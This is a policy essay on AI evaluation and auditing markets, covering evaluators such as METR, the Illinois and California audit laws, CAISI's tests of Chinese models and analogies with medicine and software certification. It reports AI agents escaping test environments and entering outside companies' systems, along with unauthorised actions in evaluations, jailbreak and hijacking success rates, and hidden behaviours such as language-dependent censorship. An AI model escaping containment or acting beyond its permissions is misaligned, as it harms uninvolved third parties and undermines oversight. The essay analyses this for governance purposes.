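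| Evaluator | Work | Client or developer |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI |
| METR | Reported on how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic | Anthropic |
| METR | Helps assess the risk of losing control of a model | EU AI Office |
| Apollo Research | Tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in under a week | Anthropic |
| Irregular | Security testing | Meta |
| Irregular | Security testing | Google |
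| Gryphon Scientific | Examined biological risks in 2023 | Anthropic |

METR and Irregular did five of these seven jobs, but seven well-publicised jobs can't show anyone's share of the market. Measuring that would require going through every recent system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) and recording each outside tester it names.

Few people and few firms work in private evaluation. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work on evaluation at OpenAI. Hadfield and Clark note that Deloitte, one of the largest accounting firms, bought Gryphon in 2024.

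Private evaluators get their money from developers, governments and donors. A developer that pays for a test can hire somebody else next time if it dislikes the result. Donors have no such interest in the result, but they can't give an evaluator access to a model, which a government contract sometimes could. METR's work for the EU AI Office might one day give it access that no developer had offered, because the European Commission has the power to appoint independent experts.

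### How regulatory markets would work

Hadfield and Clark, who first published their idea in 2019, want to turn this small trade into a regulated industry. A government would decide what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators, which could be companies or non-profits, to achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one. Each regulator would choose its own methods and could impose requirements or fines on its clients.

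Developers could switch regulators and would choose between them on cost and efficiency. In theory, they could not shop around for a lenient one, because the government would suspend or revoke the licence of any regulator that failed to deliver the required outcome.

Hadfield and Clark apply the scheme to the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The government announces when it will license red-teaming companies and the deadline for developers, including those that publish their models' weights, to hire one. A group of experts judges the applicants against a general principle: their work must justify high confidence that attackers can't use the model to get much closer to a weapon. The experts decide what "high confidence" means and replace the principle with more specific measures as they learn.

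The same regulator could hold licences from several governments. In another example, seven private regulators check whether facial-recognition software treats demographic groups equally. Three inspect the training data, three run statistical tests on the finished product, and one uses panels of people, like juries. One country licenses all seven. A second doesn't trust the panels, and a third doesn't trust inspections of training data. A company that hires one of the statistical testers can sell in all three countries, although each country may set its own target for equal treatment.

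Under mutual recognition, a country would go further and accept a test done elsewhere by a private regulator. Hadfield and Clark say a poorer country could free-ride on richer countries' oversight and keep the right to change its mind. It would still need a few people who could tell a good regulator from a bad one.

### The case for private money, and the risks

Hadfield and Clark want to involve private firms mainly to attract investment. Companies spend billions on making AI more capable because they expect to profit, and nobody has a comparable reason to spend on checking it. The paper cites an estimate from Georgetown University that only 2% of AI research concerns safety. If developers had to buy regulatory services, investors could back several competing methods and accept that some would fail, which governments are bad at. Engineers who know how the models work could also leave developers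 to start testing firms.

They concede that the market could fail in several ways:

- With only two or three developers of a given kind of AI, there may be too little work to support competing regulators.
- One regulator could become dominant, or regulators could collude.
- A private regulator might help its paying clients cheat.
- Governments might not pay for proper oversight. Hadfield and Clark give two examples: the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had no formal government oversight, and the American aviation regulator's underfunded supervision of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes.
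- After a disaster, politicians might start dictating methods again.

The most immediate problem for frontier models is a shortage of competing regulators. If six developers each hire one private regulator, and a regulator needs three clients to stay in business, the market can support only two regulators. Developers might hire separate specialists for biology and cybersecurity, which would support more firms but could leave each field with a single supplier.

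Hadfield and Clark also argue that a government could more easily oversee five or ten regulators than 1,000 AI companies. That may be true for firms that use AI in hiring or banking. But there are about as many frontier developers as there would be regulators, so overseeing the regulators would be no easier than overseeing the developers directly.

Capture (a regulator coming to serve the firms it regulates) is harder to detect when the outcome is rare. A government can count car accidents to see which regulator's clients have too many, but biological attacks are too rare for that comparison. If a regulator's five clients go a year without a disaster, the record is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly risk of up to 45% for each (1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45). The government would have to test the regulators directly, for example by giving them a model with a hidden dangerous ability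 and seeing who finds it. It would need its own skilled testers to do this, and Hadfield and Clark accept that their scheme doesn't remove that need.

### Illinois makes developers buy an audit

Illinois has adopted the proposal's purchase requirement but little else. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the act takes effect in January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Advocates had wanted the same duty in the California and New York laws, but neither final law includes it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

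The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, describes the audit in detail. The signed act may differ, but the summary in Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) agrees with the amendment on the main points.

The May text requires a developer to write and publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous and what it does about the danger. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, assesses its internal controls and describes any material deviations. The audit clause does not require the auditor to test any models.

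The state defines a catastrophe roughly as an incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. But the developer sets the thresholds for deciding whether its model could cause one, a choice Hadfield and Clark don't want to leave to developers. A company with a lax framework could follow it and get a good report.

The developer must also explain in the framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. This could bring work to evaluators such as METR, but the developer decides how much testing to buy.

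The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Payment can't depend on the findings, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other, but an auditor that hopes to be rehired next year still has a reason to please the developer. Developers also have a reason to want mild reports. Cooley, a law firm that sells advice on such audits, warns that the reports could become "roadmaps for regulators".

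Auditors get better access to documents than most evaluators have now. They may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require them to read the materials on its premises and forbid them from taking notes or making copies. The clause doesn't mention access to the model.

Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Governments elsewhere will be able to read both. This is a weak form of sharing results, because they will learn whether the company followed its own rules but perhaps not what its model can do.

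Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties are small: $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the audit requirement. Bad publicity may be a stronger reason to comply.

### California registers auditors but doesn't require audits

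California took nearly the opposite approach in September 2026, when its governor signed two laws about who may audit AI. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

SB 813 requires a state agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. The agency can also set procedures for suspending a designation. The scheme is close to Hadfield and Clark's licensing, except that it gives the private organisations no power over developers.

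The law was made much weaker before it passed. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes an earlier version with a dedicated state commission, which would have published minimum standards for AI systems and stricter ones for the safest systems. The final law gives the work to an existing agency and lets developers choose whether to use a designated organisation. They have one legal reason to do so, because if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit against a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case.

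The agency has to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the technology, but they would also help choose the criteria for their own examiners. Hadfield and Clark list dependence on industry for information as one way capture happens.

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't review their own work or assign someone who had a major role in the same subject at the client during the past year. Their reports must disclose what they couldn't examine, including gaps in their access, which would help readers judge whether an audit found no problems only because it was shallow.

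An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version forbids individuals to seek or accept such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could join the company as soon as their work on it ends. The longer ban would have been useful protection in a field where many testers come from developers and may hope to return.

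| Part of the proposal | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| Government sets the required outcome | Defines catastrophe but leaves thresholds to developers | No |
| Government licenses the private regulator | No | Optional designation, and a compulsory register for some audits |
| Developers must buy its services | Yes, from 2028 | No |
| Private regulator can penalise a developer | No | No |
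| Recognition across borders | Only of equivalent federal rules, in the May text | Reuse of similar audits where practicable |

Together, Illinois and California have most of the parts of a regulatory market. But Illinois's audits start on California's deadline for publishing its criteria, so developers will probably choose their first auditors before California has designated any.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

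On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court, so it depends entirely on the companies' goodwill.

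An external auditor under the accord might do similar work to an auditor under the Illinois law, and a company could try to use one audit for both. The law's May text would let developers follow a federal rule instead if that rule required audits at least as strict. A voluntary accord probably wouldn't qualify, because it doesn't require anything.

Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that calls for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

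Embedding evaluators in AI companies could solve the problem of short deadlines. An embedded evaluator might watch a model develop over months, including its use inside the company before release. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says evaluators will need this access. But embedding also makes the evaluator more dependent on the company, which can end the arrangement at any time.

The value of embedding evaluators in companies depends heavily on who picks them, who pays them and whether they can publish without permission. The blacked-out passages in METR's October report on Anthropic show why permission to publish matters. Few organisations can spare experienced staff to work inside several companies at once, so embedding may occupy the same small group of people for longer.

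### Two incidents and one contractor

Meta and Google each disclosed in 2026 that one of their models had entered outside companies' systems during tests run with Irregular. The two disclosures alone are weak evidence that Irregular is careless.

Suppose every contractor is equally likely to have an accident in a given test. If Irregular runs 20% of such tests, the chance that two unrelated accidents both involve it is 0.2², or 4%. The chance rises to 25% if it runs half of them and 49% if it runs 70%. The coincidence is suspicious only if Irregular runs a small share of the tests. UK AISI has counted unauthorised actions in its own evaluations, so accidents happen elsewhere too.

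The incidents show that two competing developers relied on the same contractor, Irregular. Even if Irregular is as careful as anyone, a mistake in a test environment it reuses could affect several companies at once. Shared tools carry a similar risk of shared blind spots, but a mistake in a test environment can also harm people who never agreed to take part in a test.

To determine whether the two tests shared a fault, investigators would need to know whether they used the same environment, network settings or instructions to the model. If one misconfigured environment caused both accidents, they count as one failure. If the causes differed, the explanation is more likely to be a small market or general weaknesses in how the industry isolates its tests. Investigators would also need to know how many similar tests Irregular and its competitors ran without trouble, and whether other developers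 had accidents they did not disclose.

A second contractor would limit the reach of any one mistake, but a new firm might be worse at isolating a capable agent. Shared containment rules and a duty to tell other evaluators about failures would probably reduce the risk sooner.

### Will compulsory audits create more evaluators?

MultiState says the delay until 2028 gives the safety community about a year and a half to build the expertise Illinois's law will require. That is enough time to start a firm and hire staff, but not to train many people to judge whether a frontier model is dangerous.

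In the short run, the extra money will therefore go mostly to people who already have the skills. Developers will want well-known auditors, and each audit will teach those auditors more about how the companies work. The same loop between access and skill favours the leading public institutes.

Accounting firms are the most likely newcomers. The Illinois text requires experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety, so a large firm could qualify by hiring a few specialists or paying an existing evaluator for advice. California's new law treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards as meeting several of its requirements. Firms can also enter by acquisition, as Deloitte did when it bought Gryphon. The number of auditing firms could easily double without a large increase in the number of people who can elicit a model's dangerous abilities.

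California's independence rules could push work towards newcomers, because an evaluator that designed a developer's safety process can't then audit it. But there are so few specialists that strict rules may also exclude the only people who understand the subject. A specialist could still advise one developer and audit another.

Most of the work from compulsory audits of frontier developers will be near the developers' offices, especially if auditors have to read documents on site. The Illinois audit clause doesn't exclude foreign firms, but an evaluator from Nairobi would have to pay for staff to spend weeks in California. Laws about ordinary products may create more work for evaluators in other countries. Cooley reports that Vietnam's AI law requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and after significant changes. That could give local firms steady work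 if Vietnam accepts local testers and companies obey the law.

My own expectation would be worthless without data, so it helps that some will soon exist.

| Data | Sign that supply is growing | Sign that incumbents are gaining |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators named in system cards and audit reports | New names each year | The same few names |
| People who carry out the audits | Newly trained staff | Staff hired from existing evaluators |
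| Fees and number of evaluators | Numbers rise faster than fees | Fees rise faster than numbers |
| Where evaluators work | More countries | The United States and Britain |

If fees rose by 50% and the number of qualified evaluators by only 10%, most of the new money would have gone to people already in the field. The reverse would suggest that firms were training new evaluators.

Illinois will produce some of these figures. Developers will have to summarise how far outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model, and the May text requires the summaries to be machine-readable. It also requires each audit report to list the people who worked on it, though a developer might black out their names. The main gap is fees, which neither the Illinois text nor California's two laws require anyone to publish.

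## Cases between rival states and in defence

Most of the evaluators described so far needed a developer's consent to examine its model, but a government can test a rival country's open-weight model without consent because anyone can download it. The American government has made such testing a regular job for CAISI. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate frontier models from China, measure how widely people use them, and look for security flaws and foreign influence.

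### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI started with DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published that September, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. The best American model outscored DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks.

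The security results were much worse for DeepSeek. Under a common jailbreak, its most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on it were also 12 times more likely to obey hidden malicious instructions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Such political boasting gives readers abroad good reason to want to check the results, though it doesn't make them wrong.

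Later reports were less one-sided and included some findings that an agency would have left out if it only wanted to make Chinese models look bad. In 2025, CAISI had found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. But in May 2026, CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that publicly known hijacking attacks never worked on that Chinese model. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious cyber requests, although it never refused to work on exploits (programs that attack a software flaw) when CAISI ran it as an agent.

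### Measuring the gap

CAISI also estimates how many months Chinese models trail American ones. It uses a simple form of item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. If model *i* has ability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the chance that the model succeeds is:

*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(δⱼ − θᵢ))

CAISI reports ability on a scale where a model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, the odds for GPT-5.5 are 10^(460/400), or about 14 to 1, so it succeeds about 93% of the time. The closest American match for V4 was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

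DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models only about two months old. The two estimates differ mainly because they use different benchmarks. On a set of graduate-level science questions, V4 scored 90% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. V4 fell furthest behind Opus 4.6 on three benchmarks that DeepSeek left out of its report. CAISI built one of them, a test of rewriting programs in other languages, and keeps it private. V4 scored 44% on that test and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The gap may be larger there than on the science questions because published questions leaked into V4's training data, or because V4 is weaker at this kind of task.

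The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It points out that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, while an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady one. CAISI had already taken some steps to guard against suspicions of bias. It chose its overall set of benchmarks before seeing the results, used the settings that DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. For GLM-5.2, it used the developer's prompt for mathematics, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

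These checks are good evidence that CAISI didn't run the models badly or pick tests after seeing the scores. They don't show whether it chose the right tests, since an agency can commit in advance to a set that suits it. The overall result also depends on how CAISI weights the tests. It counts its five subjects equally, but of the nine benchmarks it ran on V4, three mathematics contests share one subject and a single set of abstract puzzles makes up another. The score on the puzzle set therefore counts three times as much as the score on any one of the contests.

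The comparison of safeguards has a different weakness. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, but it tested the American models through commercial services with their developers' filters switched on. It acknowledges that Z.ai's own service might have given different results. The comparison is fair for assessing the risk from attackers, who can download GLM-5.2 and strip out its refusals, but less fair as a comparison of the companies' products.

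Other estimates of the lag are now available, including one from Epoch AI that appears in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

| Who made the estimate | Chinese model | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | About 2 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
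| UK AISI, cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The outside estimates all fall between four and eight months, so CAISI's figure for V4 is at the high end but not an outlier.

It's less clear that the figure affects policy. Amodei argues in his essay on pacing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which would make every month of the estimate important. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how big a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks the perceived threat from China matters more to them than benchmarks do. If that is right, an even more careful estimate from CAISI would change few minds.

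### What an ordinary test can miss

In November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) warned that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Its report has a classified annex, so the public can't weigh all the evidence.

One of CAISI's earlier tests gives the warning some support. CAISI (2025) asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, politically sensitive questions in four languages. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and fewer still in Spanish and Arabic. An evaluator who tested it only in English would have missed most of the censorship. But CAISI found the difference with an ordinary list of questions, so evaluators can catch at least this kind of hidden behaviour by testing in more languages.

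Allies can divide such work. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared in July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing Kimi K3's weights. The model reached an average of step 17 of 32 in UK AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones", compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished the range in one of ten attempts. The institutes could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on one benchmark of 41 tasks.

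GLM-5.2 scored 24% on that benchmark, although CAISI had reported 21.4% two weeks earlier. Different settings may explain the change, which is small compared with the gap between GLM-5.2 and the leading American models. Those models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### China's evaluators

China has written some of the world's most specific test rules. In February 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published security requirements for generative AI services. Besides the refusal tests described earlier, a company must have a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. When testers grade by hand, they must draw at least 1,000 of these questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.

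The first risks on the list concern content that violates "core socialist values". CAISI marks a model down for repeating misleading Communist Party narratives. The same answer about Taiwan could therefore pass the Chinese test and fail the American one, even if both countries used a common protocol. The two countries might one day accept each other's jailbreak results, but not each other's scores on political content.

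Several Chinese institutions also study the dangers of frontier models. The best known are the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. In 2025 a group of such institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent them abroad.

The Shanghai laboratory published a technical report in July 2025 that rated models against "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", which no model should cross. The laboratory found no model that had crossed a red line, but it couldn't rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Reporting this was fairly candid for a laboratory that develops models itself.

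Outsiders can read these thresholds and repeat many of the tests on open-weight models. They can't see the test reports that companies file with Chinese regulators before launching a chatbot, because the authorities publish the names of registered services but not their scores. It is therefore easier for a foreign government to check what the rules require than how strictly officials apply them.

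International reports don't necessarily fill this gap. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025), a United Nations University study, compares China, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Singapore. CAICT's own staff did the research on China, and SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, funded the project. The study is therefore better evidence of what Chinese institutions want than of how well they test AI systems. Its recommendations include a global benchmark for AI safety and security.

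Chinese evaluators have more trouble examining American models than CAISI has examining Chinese ones. They can't download a closed model, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer theirs in mainland China.

CAISI may lose some of its advantage. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that on 16 October the Chinese government proposed adding 40 technologies, including AI models, to its export-control list. It would ban 14 of these exports and require licences for the other 26. Companies already have to register these exports. It is unclear exactly what counts as exporting a model, as it was with the American order against Anthropic in June. If China restricted the free publication of weights, CAISI would need permission to test new Chinese models.

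### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for alerting each other to incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one has "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI". The quoted passages mention exchanging views on risks and benefits but not testing.

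Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added model testing to the American agenda on 10 November. He said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The offer is notable because the administration had recently tried to delay even Britain's tests of new models. The two positions are compatible, because sharing a written testing method doesn't give anyone access to a model.

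Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese summary promised greater cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. Trump said he and Xi favoured at least minimal safeguards. When asked what these would be, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

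Bessent later said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. By early December there was no public sign that the two governments had exchanged any test methods. An American minister put testing on the agenda, and the Chinese side's view of this is still unknown.

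### Why militaries keep their tests secret

A military test can reveal secrets even if the system passes. Pictures from a drone's camera reveal the camera's range and resolution. A test scenario shows where commanders expect to fight, and against whom.

Information about failures is the most sensitive. Suppose a program that looks for tanks finds 95% of those in the open but only 40% of those under a certain kind of netting. An enemy who learned the second figure would buy the netting, but would learn nothing from the software that calculated the two percentages.

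The US defence department publishes software of this kind through its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) programme. JATIC's free libraries are mainly for models that classify images or find objects in them. One of them, MAITE, defines common formats so a tester can swap in a different model, dataset or scoring method without rewriting the whole test. Others simulate blur and bad weather, attack a model with doctored images, or search a dataset for duplicates and wrong labels.

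Anyone can use JATIC's libraries, including the army of a potential adversary of the United States. Users have to supply their own images and models, which contain the secrets. JATIC is therefore a clear case of sharing tools without sharing results or access. It would help much less with testing a language model that advises a general, because it is difficult to decide what counts as good advice.

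NATO members have begun by adopting principles for military AI. Chin and colleagues list six, including reliability and traceability, and note that even people who share such terms may interpret them differently. The alliance's 2024 AI strategy goes further by calling for a common testing system that would draw on NATO's network of test centres.

Wider diplomacy has produced less. Governments have held summits on responsible military AI in The Hague, Seoul and, in February 2026, the Spanish city of A Coruña. In Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of principles that includes robust testing but does not specify how defence ministries should do it. The United States and China did not sign.

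Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war. Rival governments could write such scenarios together, using invented countries. In one, two early-warning systems might misread the same faulty radar signal, and each might treat the other side's response as confirmation of an attack. The scenarios would reveal no war plans, and each side could run them privately on its own systems.

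### Can rivals share ways to verify limits?

Rivals have a stronger reason to share verification methods than ordinary tests. If two governments agreed to limit the size of training runs, each would want proof that the other was complying, and neither would accept proof from a method it didn't understand. The result of a check could be just a yes or no, with everything else about the model kept secret.

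*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes one such method, which Shavit proposed in 2023. An auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be running undeclared training. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work it is doing.

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are secretly training a model. If the auditor challenges 300 chips at random, the chance of picking at least one of the 1,000 is about 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. But the check can't find a data centre the auditor doesn't know about, and it can't measure what a finished model can do.

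The main objection to sharing any test method is that a rival learns what the method's owner can detect. A government that knew how another country tested for a hidden ability could train its model until the test no longer detected it. CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 is consistent with this worry. The model withstood every publicly available hijacking attack, but it was less resistant than the closed American models when CAISI's software searched for new attacks tailored to each model. Z.ai may have trained it against the public attacks, but a moderately robust model could produce much the same results without such training.

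The objection is much weaker against Shavit's check, because a cheat who knows the procedure still doesn't know which chips the auditor will choose. Cryptographers design codes on the same principle, assuming that the enemy knows everything except the key. A benchmark's secret questions serve partly as a key, so a government could explain how it selects, runs and marks them without revealing them. But some tests for hidden abilities depend on a particular trick for eliciting them, which explaining the method would reveal.

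Even a careful description of a country's tests can reveal what it doesn't test for. If an American list of tests didn't mention sabotage triggered by a secret phrase, Chinese officials might reasonably conclude that the Americans weren't looking for it. Governments could avoid this risk by starting with methods they have already published, such as CAISI's statistics, but an exchange limited to public documents would achieve little.

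Containment is probably a better place to begin. Agents have already broken out of American and British tests, and if one escaped from a laboratory in Shanghai, it could damage a hospital in Chicago. The United States and China therefore each benefit if the other isolates its agents properly. Sharing instructions for building a safer test environment also reveals little about which dangerous abilities either side can find.

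## Comparison with medicines, software security, measurement and nuclear test monitoring

Governments were sharing testing capability in medicines, software security, measurement and nuclear test monitoring long before anyone tested a language model. The leading countries in these fields gave others tools, results or data, but did not share everything.

| Field | What countries share | Who pays | What the leaders keep | Why they share |
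|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | A grading tool for regulators, training and product reviews | Donors, governments and manufacturers | The power to approve, and companies' confidential files | Donors buy medicines for countries that can't check them |
| Software security | Certificates, mostly at low levels of assurance | Product makers pay for tests, and governments run most schemes | Deeper tests, and decisions about classified systems | Makers don't want to repeat tests in every market |
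| Measurement | Comparison exercises and calibration certificates | Each institute, with the leaders doing much of the reviewing | Places in the top-level comparisons | Separate national demands burdened exporters and the American institute |
| Nuclear tests | Sensor data and analysis | Member states, with the richest paying most | Spy satellites and their own sensor networks | No country can put sensors everywhere |

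### Medicines: grading the regulators

A medicines regulator checks a manufacturer's evidence, inspects factories, tests samples and watches for side effects after a product goes on sale. Many regulators can do only part of this, so the World Health Organization (WHO) grades them and helps them improve. The Gates Foundation, which supported the development of WHO's grading tool, says in *WHO Global Benchmarking Tool* that the tool has about 300 indicators in nine categories of work.

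The WHO puts each country at one of four maturity levels. The descriptions below follow a consultancy's article, Sathguru's *Africa’s Regulatory Transformation* (2026).

| Level | The country's regulatory system | Countries in April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has some of the necessary elements | 98 |
| 2 | Is developing and performs some essential functions | 40 |
| 3 | Is stable, works well and is integrated | 56, including level 4 |
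| 4 | Is advanced and keeps improving | Included above |

In October 2018, 100 countries were at level 1, 44 at level 2 and 50 at the top two levels. A net gain of six in three and a half years is slow. Africa has done better since then. Only four African countries (Tanzania, Ghana, Egypt and Nigeria) had reached level 3 by April 2022, but ten had by August 2026, according to Sathguru.

WHO also helps the regulators it grades. Its *WLA policy* cites a 2014 World Health Assembly resolution that asked WHO to assess regulators, help them write development plans and give them technical support. In October 2025, WHO staff spent a week in Namibia helping the regulator there grade itself and find its weaknesses. But this help reaches few people. WHO Africa's *Progress Report* (2025) counts at least 673 staff from 39 countries who received support between 2018 and 2024, or about 17 per country over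 seven years.

The WHO also assesses individual products through a process it calls prequalification. It reviews the evidence for a vaccine, medicine or diagnostic test, inspects the factory, and adds acceptable products to a list that United Nations agencies use when buying. For COVID-19, it prequalified 24 pharmaceutical products and 13 vaccines. A vaccine qualifies only if the regulator responsible for it is at level 3 or above, so a government that wants to export vaccines has a commercial reason to improve its regulator.

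A third arrangement is reliance, in which a regulator uses another regulator's review but makes its own decision. The WHO publishes lists of regulators that others can reasonably rely on. WHO (2025) counted 39 fully listed agencies, most of them European. Eglovitch (2026), in *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators*, reports that the first provisional list for medical devices, published in July 2026, has 12 regulators. Whoever uses that list keeps "ultimate responsibility" (WHO, 2026).

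The WHO can list a regulator for only some types of product. Its *List of transitional WLAs*, a provisional list for medicines and vaccines, includes Tanzania only for medicines and Viet Nam only for vaccines. Others can therefore use some of a regulator's work without the WHO first having to decide whether that regulator is good at everything.

Companies have some control here too. The WHO shares its full assessment of a product with a national regulator only if the manufacturer agrees. Manufacturers usually have a reason to agree, because the regulator can keep the product off the market.

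### Software security: issuing certificates and accepting them

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. The maker pays a laboratory to test its product, and a certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. In 1998, five countries agreed to accept one another's certificates so that makers wouldn't have to repeat the tests in each country. Their agreement grew into the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement.

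The arrangement has 36 members, of which 18 may issue certificates and 18 only accept them, according to Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA*. Membership has grown from 30 since January 2019, but the number of issuers is the same, as the announcements in Common Criteria's *News and Events* show. Poland and Qatar became issuers in that time, while Britain and New Zealand stopped.

Even 18 is now too high a count of working national schemes, because seven of the listed issuers are in the EU. National schemes there had to stop issuing new certificates in March 2026, and an EU-wide scheme replaced them, according to *One year of EUCC*, a blog post by the certification company atsec.

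The standard has seven levels of assurance, and members generally have to accept only the lowest two. A certificate at level 3 or above counts as level 2 abroad, according to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*. Recognition can extend to level 4 if the product was tested against requirements that an international group has written for that type of product. A firewall certified at level 5 in Japan without such requirements therefore counts as level 2 in Canada. Members may also refuse to rely on a certificate for systems that handle classified information.

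Until 2014, members recognized more certificates, accepting those up to level 4 without the joint requirements. Level 4 requires testers to examine some of the product's source code, and a foreign government has little chance of checking how well they did it. A similar limit on recognition might suit AI. Governments could probably accept each other's tests of a public chatbot long before they accepted a foreign team's findings about the inner workings of an unreleased model.

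Some countries have progressed from accepting certificates to issuing them. Poland took a little over four years and Singapore about 14. T-Systems, a German company, helped Singapore by hiring and training local graduates for its laboratory there, according to Computer Weekly's *Singapore can now certify security products based on Common Criteria*. A new issuer also has to certify products while experts from existing issuers watch, which gives it some of the supervised practice that a written guide can't provide. But progression isn't automatic, and Ethiopia, which joined in 2017, still only accepts certificates.

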